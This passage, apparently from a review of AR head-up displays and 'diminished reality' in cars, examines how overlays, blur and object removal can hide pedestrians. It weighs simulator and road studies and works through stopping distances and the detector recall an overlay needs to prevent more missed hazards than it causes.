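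However, the experiment exaggerates the danger of ordinary graphics. Random dots break up a letter's shape as well as lowering its contrast, and Gish and Staplin note that people could not group the dots into meaningful symbols. A driver can recognise an arrow and look past it. The test also used letters on a display instead of pedestrians on a road, so the percentages are a poor guide to how many pedestrians a driver would miss.

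### Outlines, arrows and frames

An outline hides much less than a filled shape because its middle is empty. A filled box around a pedestrian, 0.8 metres wide and 2 metres tall at the pedestrian's distance, covers 1.6 square metres of the scene, including the whole person. If only a 5-centimetre border is lit, it covers about 0.27 square metres, all of it around the person. A registration error can move one side of the border onto the pedestrian, but that side hides only a narrow strip of them.

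This advantage shrinks with distance if the lines have a fixed thickness on the display. A line 0.1° thick covers 3.5 centimetres at 20 metres but 17 centimetres at 100 metres, about a third of a person's width. Displays that can mark pedestrians only when they are far away therefore need especially thin lines.

Navigation arrows cause a different problem because they are often filled shapes that lie in the lane, where a pedestrian is in most danger. Suppose that the driver's eyes are 1.2 metres above the road and an arrow appears to lie on the lane from 20 to 50 metres ahead. The driver's line of sight to the far end of the arrow passes 72 centimetres above the road at the near end. The arrow therefore covers the legs of anyone standing there, or the lower 60% of a child 1.2 metres tall. An arrow painted on the road would not hide the child, because the child would block the driver's view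 of the paint.

A speed readout is easier to place. Gish and Staplin conclude that it is best placed roughly 6° to 10° below the driver's line of sight. From the same eye height, that part of the view contains the road about 7 to 11 metres ahead, and a car at 50 km/h covers that distance in less than a second. A readout there hides little that the driver could still avoid at that speed, but it could hide a small child in front of a car pulling away from a crossing.

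Today's displays are small, which also limits how much they can cover. Hansols, Hermann and Brunnström, in *Perceptual and Safety Aspects of Augmented Reality Head-Up Displays in Cars*, tested navigation graphics with 15 drivers in a Volvo on public roads and suggest that the limited projection area may be an advantage for this reason. But it is a weak safeguard, because a typical AR-HUD, with its 10° field of view, can still cover the full width of a lane at 20 metres.

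AR glasses can hide part of the road even when they are switched off. A rim 8 millimetres wide and 16 millimetres from the eye blocks about 18° of that eye's view by day, assuming a pupil 3 millimetres across, or more than 6 metres of street at a distance of 20 metres. The other eye can usually see what is behind the inner part of the frame, but the nose blocks its view of the far side. The driver has to turn their head to check there, most importantly at junctions.

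### Do drivers respond worse when graphics cover more?

The most direct test of graphics covering the driver's view took place in a Porsche driving simulator. Participants drove with five navigation designs. One was a filled blue band that covered everything along the route, including other vehicles. Another was the same band with gaps where moving vehicles would block it from view. The other three were a pair of lines along the edges of the route, a row of boomerang shapes, and the arrow of a conventional head-up display. On each drive, the car ahead braked abruptly.

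Average braking times ranged from 0.92 seconds with the conventional arrow to 1.09 seconds with the pair of lines, and the differences were not statistically significant. But five participants took a wrong turn with the full band and five with the lines, compared with one with the band that had gaps and none with the boomerangs or the conventional arrow. Covering part of the scene does not explain this pattern well, since the boomerangs did that too.

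The result is reassuring about covering a car, but not conclusive. Simulator sickness and recording faults left only 19 people in the analysis, and a difference of 0.17 seconds, if real, would add more than 2 metres to the stopping distance at 50 km/h. A braking car directly ahead is also large and visibly gets closer, so a transparent blue layer may barely hide it. The experiment did not include a pedestrian in dark clothes, who would be harder to see.

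*Spatial Plane Positioning of AR-HUD Graphics* (2025) compared navigation graphics that lay flat on the road, stood upright or combined the two. In the experiment, 45 people watched simulated drives and pressed a button when a light turned red, the car ahead braked or a pedestrian rushed out. They missed 61 of 405 events (15%), with no significant difference between the designs. They rated their workload lower with flat graphics (26 out of 100) than with upright ones (40). Every video contained graphics, so the experiment cannot show how many of the misses the graphics caused.

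A graphic's position may matter more when it overlaps a hazard, as in the road videos that Chen and colleagues used. The overlap in those videos was brief, so a graphic that stays in front of a hazard for longer could do more harm.

Simulators may also understate the loss of contrast at night. Gabbard, Smith and colleagues (2019) point out in *AR DriveSim* that most researchers draw the graphics directly into the simulated road scene instead of using a separate AR display. The same screen or projector then shows both the graphics and the pedestrians, and it can seldom reproduce both the darkness of an unlit road and the glare of an overly bright HUD.

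Designers have tried to cover less of the road without making the route harder to follow. Schneider (2020), in *Navigation in the Augmented Reality Head-up Display*, compared a solid fishbone-shaped path with a dotted version in a prototype car. People tend to see a row of dots as one line, so the dots can mark the route while leaving the road visible between them. *A real-world driving experiment to collect expert knowledge* (2019) calls the approach promising. The evidence consists mainly of navigation errors and the opinions of experts in design, displays and sales, so it is unknown whether the gaps help a driver spot a pedestrian.

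### When a distant graphic covers a nearer car

If one object covers part of another, people see the covering object as nearer. A HUD can make this cue misleading because its light appears on top of everything. An arrow meant for a junction 50 metres ahead may lie across the back of a van at 20 metres. The driver then has conflicting information about how far away the arrow is, and could take it to mean an earlier turning or see it as floating in front of the van.

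Brightness can add to the confusion at night. *Effects of Luminance Contrast on Depth Perception in Optical See-Through Augmented Reality* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) cites a 1982 experiment by Egusa in which the object with the highest contrast looked nearest when all the objects were brighter than their background. A glowing arrow is usually the brightest thing on a dark road, so it may look closer than the junction it marks.

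Gish and Staplin find little support for another concern, that a HUD image makes the eyes focus too near and so makes real objects look smaller and further away. An experiment with a HUD from a military aircraft detected no such change in focus, and other work suggests that any effect on apparent size would be small.

Software can correct the order by cutting a hole in the arrow where the van is, which requires the van's outline and distance. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the software cuts no hole for them, so an arrow is most likely to cover the pedestrians that the overlay fails to mark. A registration error can also put the hole in the wrong place and leave part of a detected pedestrian behind the arrow.

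Software that checks whether graphics are blocking objects faces the same difficulty. *Real-Time Visual Obstruction Detection in Surgical Augmented Reality* (2026) describes a system that recognises surgical tools, traces their outlines and checks whether a graphic is covering them. The system can only protect the surgeon's view of a tool it has recognised. Recognition is harder on a road, where objects are much more varied than the tools in an operating theatre.

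In *ARTOO-DARTU* (2026), people did a simulated warehouse task alongside robots. The information in their AR display improved performance only when the system actively kept graphics from blocking important objects. This is some evidence that clearing the view is worth the effort, although driving is faster than the warehouse task and a blocked view is more dangerous on the road.

### Clutter around an object

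A graphic can make a pedestrian harder to see even when it doesn't overlap them. Gish and Staplin distinguish optical contrast loss, which requires overlap, from visual masking, in which a nearby image interferes with how the brain processes the object. They attribute most HUD interference to overlapping light, but because of masking, moving a graphic just clear of a pedestrian may not fully solve the problem.

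A 1994 study by Bossi, Ward and Parkes provides some evidence that night-vision displays can make things around them harder to notice. A simulated display that enhanced the road ahead made people worse at detecting targets around it, especially those close to its edge. Gish and Staplin favour the explanation that the display narrowed people's attention, so the study cannot show how much of the harm was visual rather than attentional.

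Sharfi and Shinar found a similar problem with much simpler graphics. According to Gabbard and colleagues, they highlighted the lane markings in a desktop simulation of night driving. Drivers felt more confident and had a lower workload, but they became worse at detecting unexpected obstacles. Lines at the edges of the lane would hide little of an obstacle in the middle, so drivers probably didn't miss obstacles because the graphics covered them. The bright lines may have made darker objects harder to notice, or drivers may have watched the lines more and the road between them less.

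The amount of clutter also depends on the street. *Effects of Driving Task Demands and Information Load on AR-HUD Cognitive Efficiency* treats scene complexity and the amount of information on the display as loads that add up, and warns that their total can exceed what a driver can process. Six labels might be harmless on an empty motorway but too many at a city junction, where shop signs, parked cars and pedestrians already compete for the driver's attention. An overlay that marks every person it detects draws the most boxes on the busiest streets, where the driver can process the fewest.

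## Is it safe to blur or remove things from a driver's view?

Blurring or removing part of a busy street scene might leave the driver with more attention for a pedestrian at the kerb, but a software mistake could hide that pedestrian.

### The case for showing less

Advertisers design billboards to attract attention, and drivers rarely need anything on them. *BLURDRIVING* (Li, Colley and colleagues, 2026) cites research that ranks billboards among the strongest sources of visual distraction on the road, and other work that also identifies buildings and roadside sculptures as distractions.

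Wögerbauer, Bernhard and Hecht (2024) point out in *Synthetic Displays and Their Potential for Driver Assistance Systems* that a display that processes or rebuilds the scene can leave things out, unlike a window or mirror. People take longer to find things in a cluttered scene, so removing irrelevant objects could shorten the search.

Some evidence for this comes from indoor tasks. In *FocusAdapt*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people to organise a room containing 16 irrelevant objects and to assemble blocks with 13 irrelevant ones among them. Removing only the five or so irrelevant items that each person had looked at longest reduced mental demand and saved time, as did removing all of them. However, the partly cleared condition always came in a second session, after people had done each task twice, so practice may explain some of the gain. Participants also wanted to keep some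 of the irrelevant objects, partly because these helped them keep their bearings.

Li and colleagues chose blur as a compromise between leaving an object alone and deleting it. Blur removes the lettering and sharp edges that tempt a driver to read a billboard, but keeps the object's position and movement visible. They argue that the brain guides physical actions through a pathway that does not depend on fine detail, citing an experiment by Mann and colleagues in which people did well at a demanding interception task even with much poorer vision.

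This argument has a gap. People who intercept something already know what they are watching, but a driver first has to recognise that the blurred shape beside a parked car is a child. Li and colleagues themselves say that the pathway that identifies objects uses fine detail.

Wögerbauer and colleagues tested whether people can judge traffic with the scenery removed. They analysed data from 27 people, who imagined waiting on the shoulder of a motorway while watching a small monitor that served as a side mirror. A vehicle approached for 1.5 seconds and vanished, and participants pressed a key when they thought it would have reached them. The correct answer averaged 1.5 seconds, while estimates averaged 1.93 seconds with full scenery, 1.95 with little more than the road markings, and 1.86 with the vehicle alone on a grey background. These differences were not statistically significant, so removing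 the scenery neither clearly harmed nor clearly improved this one judgement. Participants knew which vehicle to watch, and the software never removed it.

### How a hazard can disappear

When an overlay that only adds marks misses a pedestrian, the driver may still notice them because they stay in view. A system that removes things can hide a pedestrian it fails to detect. How often this happens depends on how the system decides what to remove.

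A system that hides only what its detector recognises as clutter can still hide a pedestrian. The detector might mistake the pedestrian for part of a billboard, which is easy to imagine when the billboard shows people. It might also draw the billboard's outline too loosely and include someone standing in front of it.

The opposite rule, to hide everything except recognised hazards, is more dangerous because it also hides every pedestrian the detector misses. With the detector that Onyenweaku and colleagues tested, it would blur or delete more than a quarter of pedestrians who are mostly blocked from view, the people a driver already finds hardest to see.

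Removing an object can also hide what is behind it. Imagine a cyclist riding behind a parked van, out of sight of both the driver and the camera. Normally, a driver who sees the van at least knows that somebody could be behind it. If the software replaces the van with an invented background, most likely an empty road, the driver loses that warning. If the cyclist's front wheel shows beyond the bumper, the invented road may cover that too, a danger that Jansen and colleagues acknowledge in MIRAGE. The driver could also hit the van, which is still there.

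Even a correct removal can take away information that helps drivers predict what others will do. A bus at a stop, for example, suggests that passengers may cross in front of it. Jansen and colleagues also describe a driver flashing headlights to warn of a hazard and people at the roadside trying to attract attention after an accident. Blur can remove subtler signals, such as where people are looking. Two of the experts who tried MIRAGE said it made them feel more anonymous because they could no longer tell whether anyone was looking at them. A driver who can't see where a pedestrian is looking can't judge whether that person has noticed the car. The pedestrian may see the driver facing them and assume the driver can see them clearly.

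The driver may not know that anything is missing. In the second half of Wögerbauer and colleagues' experiment, the monitor no longer showed the side of the participant's own car, normally visible at the edge of a mirror. Eleven of the 27 participants said they had not noticed. Participants' average estimate of how long an approaching vehicle would take to arrive also rose from 1.84 to 1.98 seconds. At 100 km/h, a vehicle covers about 4 metres in the extra 0.14 seconds they thought they had. Some of this increase may come from fatigue or practice, because the car was always hidden in the second half. But the increase suggests that an object with no obvious importance can still help people judge time and distance.

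Jansen and colleagues suggest a button or voice command that immediately restores the full view, but note that people may not think to use it if they don't realise something has changed. Leaving a trace of the object might help. In *Towards Understanding Diminished Reality*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues found that people trying such effects in virtual rooms valued outlines that kept them aware of what the software had faded. When participants could choose what to fade, they selected about 30% of objects on average and generally left visible anything they might bump into. A driver following the same rule could fade a billboard high above the road, but not a parked car.

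A visible trace can itself distract drivers. One of Li and colleagues' participants said that blur "made me pay more attention to what the content actually was". Designers therefore have to choose between an effect that drivers notice and may try to see through, and one they may not notice at all.

### Two experiments on blurred streets

Li and colleagues ran the most direct tests of blur in manual driving. Participants wore a virtual-reality headset and used a steering wheel to drive through a city with pedestrians, traffic and eye-catching billboards. The software could blur buildings, vehicles, advertisements, pedestrians and roadside objects such as trees and benches, each to a different degree. It kept everything near the driver sharp, blurred the chosen objects in a band beyond that, and left the far distance sharp to help with orientation.

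Each participant first completed 19 drives along a straight road with four junctions so that an optimisation program could find suitable settings. In the first 13 drives, the settings varied from drive to drive but were the same for every participant. For the last six, the program chose settings based on the participant's earlier results, to raise their feeling of safety and driving score and lower their reported workload. The driving score measured how smoothly the participant accelerated and braked, and fell to zero if they ran a red light, hit something, or exceeded 50 km/h for more than five seconds.

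In the first study, 23 people then drove a longer route once with their personalised blur and once without. Their driving, feeling of safety and workload did not differ significantly between the two drives.

The second study made the task harder by raising the maximum number of vehicles from 40 to 80. It compared personalised blur, no blur and a preset that strongly blurred advertisements, buildings and roadside objects but never pedestrians or vehicles. Each of the 24 participants drove with all three settings, both with and without a memory task in which they listened to a sequence and pressed a button when an item matched the one two places earlier. Two more people had dropped out with severe cybersickness, which is motion sickness caused by virtual reality.

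Blur again had no significant effect on collisions, red-light violations, speeding, average speed, the driving score or how far the car strayed from its intended path. It had a significant overall effect on mental demand, but no two versions differed reliably in follow-up comparisons.

Participants' opinions leaned against blur, especially in the busier second study.

| Participants' choice | First study | Second study |
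|---|---|---|
| Preferred a version with blur | 10 | 7 |
| Preferred no blur | 13 | 17 |
| Thought a version with blur safer | 9 | 7 |
| Thought no blur safer | 14 | 17 |

Drivers who liked blur said it freed their attention from irrelevant details, while others reported dizziness, fatigue or less confidence in their own judgement. A driver in the first study said, "I fear about the things unknown." Li and colleagues suggest that these opposite reactions may have cancelled each other out in the averages. If so, blur could have helped some drivers and harmed others even where the average showed no difference.

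### Why a null result does not show that blur is safe

These experiments could have missed a serious effect of blur on driving, even though they found no significant one. The memory task made participants feel clearly less safe and raised their workload, yet it also had no significant effect on any of the driving measures. If those measures could not detect the effect of a demanding second task, they might not detect a harmful effect of blur either.

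The driving score rewards smooth driving, so a driver who overlooks a pedestrian and doesn't brake may score higher than one who sees the pedestrian and slows down, unless there is a collision. The first driver may also feel safer, because they don't know about the danger. A program that rewards smooth driving and a feeling of safety could therefore favour settings that hide hazards. The results don't show that this happened, but the score could not have detected it.

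Neither study included a sudden hazard, such as a child running into the road, and Li and colleagues did not measure reaction times to hazards or track participants' eyes. Even with such a test, 24 drivers would be too few to rule out a serious risk. If each driver had met one child while driving with blur and all 24 had stopped in time, the true failure rate could still be as high as 12%, because about one in 20 groups of 24 drivers would have no failures at that rate.

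The virtual city also had no risk of misclassification, because the software had exact labels for which pixels belonged to a billboard and which to a pedestrian. A system on a real road would depend on a detector, which can make mistakes.

Even without blur, the headset showed less detail than normal eyesight. It spreads 2,448 pixels over a 120° field of view, or about 20 per degree, compared with roughly 60 per degree for normal eyesight. A pedestrian 100 metres away would be about 20 pixels tall and 6 wide. Drivers on real roads see more detail, so blur could affect them more than it affected these participants.

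### Was a critical hazard ever blurred?

The preset in the second study never blurred pedestrians or vehicles, so it could only test the effect of blurring the background. The personalised settings could blur both, and the amount of blur varied widely between participants. After the first study, at least one driver said they sometimes had to concentrate harder to be sure of seeing a distant pedestrian, apparently because of the blur, although they also found that blur made them more focused.

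Some drivers therefore probably saw blurred pedestrians and vehicles that were behaving normally. But the researchers staged no emergencies, so the experiments did not test whether a driver could respond in time if a blurred person suddenly became a danger.

The software left the area close to the car unblurred. Blur began at 30 metres while participants' settings were being personalised, and at 40 metres in the second study's conditions. Whether this is enough depends on the stopping distance, which is the distance the car travels before the driver brakes plus its braking distance. At speed *v*, with reaction time *t* and deceleration *a*, the stopping distance is *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*).

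At 50 km/h, a car travels 13.9 metres a second. It covers 20.8 metres during a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and another 13.8 metres while braking at 7 metres per second squared, about 35 metres in total. If the driver recognises a stationary pedestrian only when the pedestrian becomes sharp at 30 metres, the car reaches them at 29 km/h. If the pedestrian becomes sharp at 40 metres, the car stops about 5 metres short.

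The table shows how quickly that margin disappears. The wet road is a hypothetical case with a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared.

| Conditions at 50 km/h | Stopping distance | Speed on reaching a person first recognised at 30 m | Speed on reaching a person first recognised at 40 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road, 1.5 s reaction | 35 m | 29 km/h | Stops in time |
| Dry road, 2 s reaction | 42 m | 46 km/h | 17 km/h |
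| Wet road, 1.5 s reaction | 45 m | 39 km/h | 23 km/h |

The longer reaction time is plausible because people respond more slowly to events they don't expect. On a dry road, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds can stop within the 30-metre zone only at speeds up to about 45 km/h, and within the 40-metre zone only up to about 55 km/h.

Oncoming vehicles need far more room. If two cars approach each other in the same lane, each at 50 km/h, each needs 35 metres to stop, so both drivers have to react when they are about 70 metres apart. Personalised settings could still blur a vehicle at that distance.

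These calculations describe a bad case, since a blurred pedestrian remains partly visible and the driver may react before the person becomes sharp. But good drivers ease off early when they see somebody walking towards the kerb 80 metres ahead, so even if the sharp zone covers the full stopping distance, some of the people they watch for will still be blurred.

### What nine experts thought after a ride

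Jansen and colleagues let people try similar effects on real roads, though only as passengers. Nine specialists in car interfaces, five from universities and four from industry, saw nine effects demonstrated and chose which to use on a 15-minute ride around Ulm University. Afterwards, they rated their agreement with several statements about each effect, including that they would use it while driving manually, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

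Outlines and boxes did best on this question but averaged only 3.33, below the neutral score of 4. Blur did worst, at 1.67. Its low score was probably not due to a technical failure, because the experts rated blur significantly better than removal for working as expected. Two of them also liked blur during the ride because it reduced distractions while leaving them aware of their surroundings. People can apparently like an effect as passengers but not want it while driving.

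In written comments, some experts saw value in highlighting pedestrians or reducing distractions for a driver. Others worried that an unreliable overlay could distort the driver's view, and several called it dangerous to remove information or add distracting graphics. One rejected both, writing "highly dangerous, neither having more information nor less would improve safety." Removal also unsettled some passengers. An expert described it as scary because the car was responding to vehicles the wearer could no longer see.

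These opinions can help identify problems that a simulator might hide, such as delays and false backgrounds in moving traffic. They also show that people who design car interfaces have serious doubts about using the effects in manual driving. However, nobody in the study steered while wearing the headset, and the experts were asked only what they would use, so the study did not measure how many hazards they would miss.

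The ranking is also uncertain. On the manual-driving question, the differences between the visual effects were not statistically significant, and only five of the nine experts used blur during the ride. The other four rated it after seeing a demonstration and a video. All nine were between 24 and 37 years old, and older drivers might react differently to blur. The ratings are a good reason to test blur cautiously, but they don't measure how dangerous it is.

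### Showing what an object hides

Some systems make an object transparent to show what is really behind it, which can give a driver more information about the road. Blurring an object or covering it with an invented background can only remove information.

Visually removing the pillars beside the windscreen could help drivers see hazards. A pillar 10 centimetres wide and 70 centimetres from the driver's eyes hides a strip about a metre wide from both eyes 20 metres away, enough to conceal a pedestrian. Showing live video from an outside camera on the pillar, matched to the driver's point of view, could make that person visible.

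Lindemann and Rigoll (2017), in *A diminished reality simulation for driver-car interaction with transparent cockpits*, simulated a car body that drivers could see through. Participants preferred large transparent areas to small ones but disagreed about how transparent they should be. A follow-up, *Examining the impact of see-through cockpits on driving performance* (2017), reports early data on driving paths, which suggested that a transparent cockpit could help drivers control the car's position on the road. The level of transparency made no difference. The follow-up also describes plans for a larger study and for tests with deliberate head-tracking errors.

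Better control of the car's position is an advantage, but it does not show that drivers would notice more pedestrians. In a later simulation, *Acceptance and user experience of driving with a see-through cockpit*, people overtaking in a narrow space preferred a fixed projection to a head-worn version. This comparison concerned acceptance and user experience, so it cannot show which version would prevent more collisions.

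Seeing through another vehicle is harder because the picture has to come from that vehicle. Li and colleagues describe a system by Ferreira and colleagues in which a truck or bus sends video from its front camera to the car behind, so that the driver can check for oncoming traffic before overtaking. The system was promising, but poor alignment, delays and added visual complexity sometimes confused drivers. If the video arrives 0.3 seconds late, a car approaching at 90 km/h is 7.5 metres closer than it appears. The truck must also remain recognisable so that the driver can keep a safe distance from it.

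A see-through effect can mislead a driver if its picture is out of date. A careful driver leans forward to look around an opaque pillar, but may see no need to if the pillar looks transparent. A frozen picture of an empty pavement could therefore be more dangerous than the pillar itself. A system that uses a generated background instead of live video has this problem even when it is working normally. MIRAGE can make a building look transparent, but it does not have the extra cameras needed to show who is actually behind it.

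### Checking the risk before hiding something

A Toyota patent, *Concealment system for improved safe driving* (Shiraishi, Kim and Masuda, 2021), describes a computer that identifies a distracting object, estimates the risk of hiding it and conceals it only if the risk is below a threshold. The risk can depend on the object's size and speed, whether people are involved, whether the object carries important information, where other vehicles are heading and how attentive the driver is.

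This check is sensible because the patent's list of possible distractions includes pedestrians, cyclists, construction work and emergency vehicles as well as billboards. But the recognition errors that can lead the system to remove the wrong object can also make the check fail. In one version, the computer looks up a stored risk value for the type of object it has recognised, so if it mistakes a pedestrian for a billboard, it uses the risk of hiding a billboard.

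The replacement picture can also hide people. Shiraishi and colleagues propose downloading a background from a public database such as Google Street View and aligning it with the driver's current view. A photograph taken months ago can show the wall behind a billboard but not the person standing there now. The patent's main version also uses a transparent head-up display, so the picture would have to be brighter than the billboard to hide it, and that would wash out anyone standing in front of the billboard too.

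The patent also describes using augmented-reality goggles to cover the driver's phone screen and hide new notifications. This could reduce a known distraction with much less risk than hiding things on the road, provided that the cover stays on the phone when the driver's head moves.

In the patent, Shiraishi and colleagues reason that hiding an accident in the driver's own lane would be risky, but that an accident on the shoulder may be safe to hide because it would only distract the driver. However, people often get out of their cars after an accident, and a driver who cannot see the scene has no reason to slow down or give them room.

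## Do overlays prevent more missed hazards than they cause?

An overlay that makes drivers overlook some unmarked pedestrians may still be worth having if it helps them notice enough marked ones. Most experiments that tested for this benefit used marks prepared in advance by the researchers, without the mistakes a real detector would make, so their results show what an overlay can do at its best.

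### Stopping for a pedestrian in a car park

In *Augmented Reality Pedestrian Collision Warning*, Kim (2017) tested warnings outdoors with 16 drivers. Support came largely from Honda's research institute. The drivers crossed a large car park at 15 mph (24 km/h) and had to stop for anyone who stepped out. An actor stepped out when the car was 16.7 or 33.5 metres away, 2.5 or 5 seconds before it would reach them. The head-up display showed nothing, the word "BRAKE", or a "virtual shadow", a dome-shaped graphic that seemed to lie on the ground where the pedestrian was. The car's satellite position triggered the warnings, so they were always right.

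With the pedestrian 33.5 metres away, drivers stopped in 17% to 18% less distance with the shadow than with no warning, a reduction of about 4.6 metres. "BRAKE" reduced the distance by 50%, or about 12 metres. At 16.7 metres, the shadow did not shorten the stopping distance, although drivers braked less sharply with it. The reductions therefore came where drivers, on average, already had enough room to stop, since Kim's figures imply that they needed only about 25 of the 33.5 metres without any warning. Occasional failures to stop in time matter more for safety than these averages. Twice, a driver without a warning stopped only after passing the pedestrian, but two cases are too few to show how often a warning would prevent this.

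The word "BRAKE" probably worked so well because drivers obeyed it at once. All of them pressed the brake before they looked at the pedestrian, whereas about three quarters of drivers shown the shadow looked first. Kim did not test false warnings, but drivers who saw a false "BRAKE" would have braked unnecessarily, while many of those shown a false shadow would have had a chance to see that the road was clear.

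Kim also excluded two drivers from the analysis because they ignored the warnings completely, so the averages probably overstate the warnings' effect on drivers in general.

### When boxes made people notice less

Kim's simulator experiment compared the virtual shadow with the more familiar box. Undergraduates sat in a real car body and mimicked driving while a film of city streets played in front of them. They saw no marks, a red box around every pedestrian, or a shadow only for pedestrians heading into the car's path. The experiment included no deliberately wrong marks. The film stopped without warning while marks were in view, and the students answered questions about the scene. The table shows the share of correct answers from the 23 students in the analysis.

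| Question | No marks | Boxes | Virtual shadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where were the pedestrians? | 83% | 43% | 87% |
| Which were heading into the car's path? | 48% | 30% | 87% |
| Was a collision possible? | 30% | 26% | 70% |
| What did the signs and signals require? | 91% | 57% | 87% |

The boxes made students worse at locating the pedestrians they marked. Students told Kim afterwards that the boxes looked like clutter. They were also largely unaware that they were doing badly. With boxes, they gave a confident wrong answer about where the pedestrians were 52% of the time, compared with 13% without marks.

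The shadow did far better, but this was partly because of the questions asked. It appeared only for people heading into the car's path, so it showed students which people those were. On the simpler question of where the pedestrians were, 20 students answered correctly with the shadow and 19 with no marks. Each percentage is based on one answer per student, and none of the students was controlling a car.

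Boxes have also produced good results. *Augmented Reality for Safer Pedestrian-Vehicle Interactions* (Noyce, Nassereddine and Santiago-Chaparro, 2018) describes a simulator study by Phan and colleagues in which a box highlighted each pedestrian and an alert followed if a collision was likely. Drivers pressed the accelerator less and braked less urgently with these cues than without them. They noticed the box before they noticed the pedestrian, which helps only when the system displays a box.

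### Quicker responses and longer looks ahead

Noyce and colleagues' own experiment, which the US Department of Transportation helped fund, is weaker evidence than its title suggests. It tested a dashboard icon with a beep, not an overlay. Nineteen people drove through a simulated landscape and pressed a button whenever they saw a pedestrian or cyclist. The warnings came 20, 30 or 40 seconds before the driver reached the pedestrian or cyclist, and none were false. The experiment compared these events with events that had no warning.

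*Advanced Warning System for Safer Interaction Between Vehicles and Vulnerable Road Users* (Nassereddine, Santiago-Chaparro and Noyce, 2020) reports that drivers pressed the button 101.5 metres away on average with a warning and 93.7 metres away without one. The paper calls this difference significant, but the p-value was 0.088 on a one-sided test, above the usual limit of 0.05. The analysis also dropped the events that drivers never noticed, so it cannot show whether the warnings prevented misses. A clearer benefit was that drivers slowed down after 72% of the warnings, by about 8 km/h on average, which gives them more time even if they see the pedestrian no sooner.

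In *Contact-analog Warnings on Windshield Displays promote Monitoring the Road Scene*, Haeuslschmid, Schnurr and colleagues had eighteen people follow a car in a simulator while footballs appeared ahead. The drivers had to press a button if a ball was rolling towards the road, where a child might follow it. They drove once with no warning, once with a warning triangle in a fixed place on a head-up display, and once with the triangle laid over the ball. Every ball triggered the triangle, but half of the balls were rolling away from the road. The overlay therefore missed no hazards, and half of its warnings were false alarms.

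Drivers judged 89% of the balls correctly without a display, 90% with the HUD and 89% with the overlay. The triangle was unlikely to improve accuracy because it showed that there was a ball but not which way it was rolling. The displays saved time when the ball was far to the side. At 21° from straight ahead, drivers took about 2.6 seconds to respond without help and 2.2 seconds with either display, and a car at 50 km/h travels more than 5 metres in the time saved. Placing the triangle on the ball gave no advantage over the fixed triangle.

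The overlay's advantage over the HUD was that drivers kept their eyes on the car ahead for longer, 6.9 seconds at a time compared with 5.4 with the HUD and 5.1 without a display, but they were no better at keeping the right distance from that car.

Volvo's road test also measured where drivers looked. Hansols and colleagues had 15 people follow a route of about 7 kilometres with AR navigation and then return with guidance on a conventional HUD. All 15 glanced down less often with AR. However, the conventional guidance appeared in the lower part of the view, so drivers had to look down to see it. The count also treated looking at the AR graphics as looking at the road. The team had programmed the graphics for the route in advance, so the test involved no detector that could make errors. It also included no hazards.

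A newer study with Volvo, Allander and Hassan's *Interaction Design of Augmented Reality Head-Up Displays* (2026), used an eye tracker to compare AR navigation with driving without a HUD. The 20 drivers, on real roads, reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with AR, and looked less at the car's centre screen. This is good evidence that AR makes navigation easier, but it doesn't show whether drivers used the attention they saved to notice pedestrians.

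### How good does the detector have to be?

Suppose that a detector has recall *r*, and that drivers miss a share *m* of the hazards it marks and a share *u* of those it leaves unmarked. The share of all hazards they miss with the overlay is then

*rm* + (1 − *r*)*u*

In a hypothetical example, drivers miss 10% of hazards without an overlay. With one, they miss 4% of marked hazards and 25% of unmarked ones, because they rely on the marks. If the overlay marks 90% of hazards, drivers miss 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 25% = 6.1% of all hazards, so the overlay prevents a net 3.9 misses per 100 hazards.

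Each marked hazard lowers the driver's chance of a miss by 6 percentage points, and each unmarked one raises it by 15. To prevent at least as many misses as it causes, the overlay must therefore mark at least 2.5 hazards for each one it leaves out, a recall of about 71%. If drivers miss a share *b* of hazards without an overlay, and with one miss a share *m* of marked hazards and *u* of unmarked ones, the break-even recall is (*u* − *b*)/(*u* − *m*). The next table shows the break-even recall under other assumptions, again with drivers missing 10% of hazards without an overlay.

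| Unmarked hazards missed | Break-even recall if drivers miss 4% of marked hazards | Break-even recall if drivers miss 8% of marked hazards |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 15% | 45% | 71% |
| 25% | 71% | 88% |
| 40% | 83% | 94% |

In the top row, drivers keep searching as carefully as before, as they seemed to in the simulator experiment by Rusch and colleagues, so any detector is better than none. If drivers rely heavily on the marks, or if the marks help only a little, even a good detector may cause more missed hazards than it prevents. At a threshold of 0.5, the four detectors in the earlier table from Khoshkdahan and colleagues found between 56% and 92% of pedestrians, so only some would meet a 71% requirement.

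### When drivers and detectors miss the same people

The first example overstates the overlay's benefit because it assumes that the hazards the detector misses are no harder for the driver to see than the ones it marks. In practice, a pedestrian who is wearing dark clothes or half hidden by a van is hard for both the detector and the driver to see, so the overlay mostly marks people the driver would have noticed anyway.

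This example again assumes a detector with 90% recall. Unaided drivers miss 8% of the hazards it can detect and 28% of those it can't, which still averages 10%. Marking hazards cuts the first rate from 8% to 4%, while reliance on the overlay raises the second from 28% to 55%. The table shows the results for 1,000 hazards, both in this case and in one where reliance raises the second rate to 70%.

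| Situation | Missed out of 900 detectable hazards | Missed out of 100 undetectable hazards | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overlay | 72 | 28 | 100 (10%) |
| Overlay, 55% of undetectable hazards missed | 36 | 55 | 91 (9.1%) |
| Overlay, 70% of undetectable hazards missed | 36 | 70 | 106 (10.6%) |

The overlay prevents a net nine misses per 1,000 hazards, compared with 39 in the first example, although recall is the same. If drivers miss more than 64% of the undetectable hazards, the overlay causes more misses than it prevents.

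An overlay can also reduce total misses while making the road more dangerous for the people who were already hardest to see. Without an overlay, the undetectable hazards account for 28 of the 100 misses. In the second row, they account for 55 of 91. A pedestrian in plain view becomes safer, but the man in the dark coat becomes nearly twice as likely to go unseen.

Drivers and detectors do not always miss the same hazards. Reflective strips caused two of the cars in the IIHS braking tests to fail, but would probably have helped a human driver. Thermal cameras work in the dark, so they may detect hazards that drivers miss. An overlay built on such a camera would put many of its marks where drivers need them, and could prevent more misses than the first example suggests.

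### Which of these numbers are known?

Recall is the best-measured quantity in the formula, but most measurements are of research detectors and use single images rather than whole encounters. Recall also changes with the conditions, so an overlay may prevent as many missed hazards as it causes during the day but not at night.

Unaided miss rates have been measured only in particular tests. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard's drivers missed or responded late to 3.5% of events when the display showed no text, and Kim's students located pedestrians wrongly 17% of the time when the pedestrians were not marked. Both groups knew that somebody would check what they had noticed, so neither figure is an estimate for ordinary driving.

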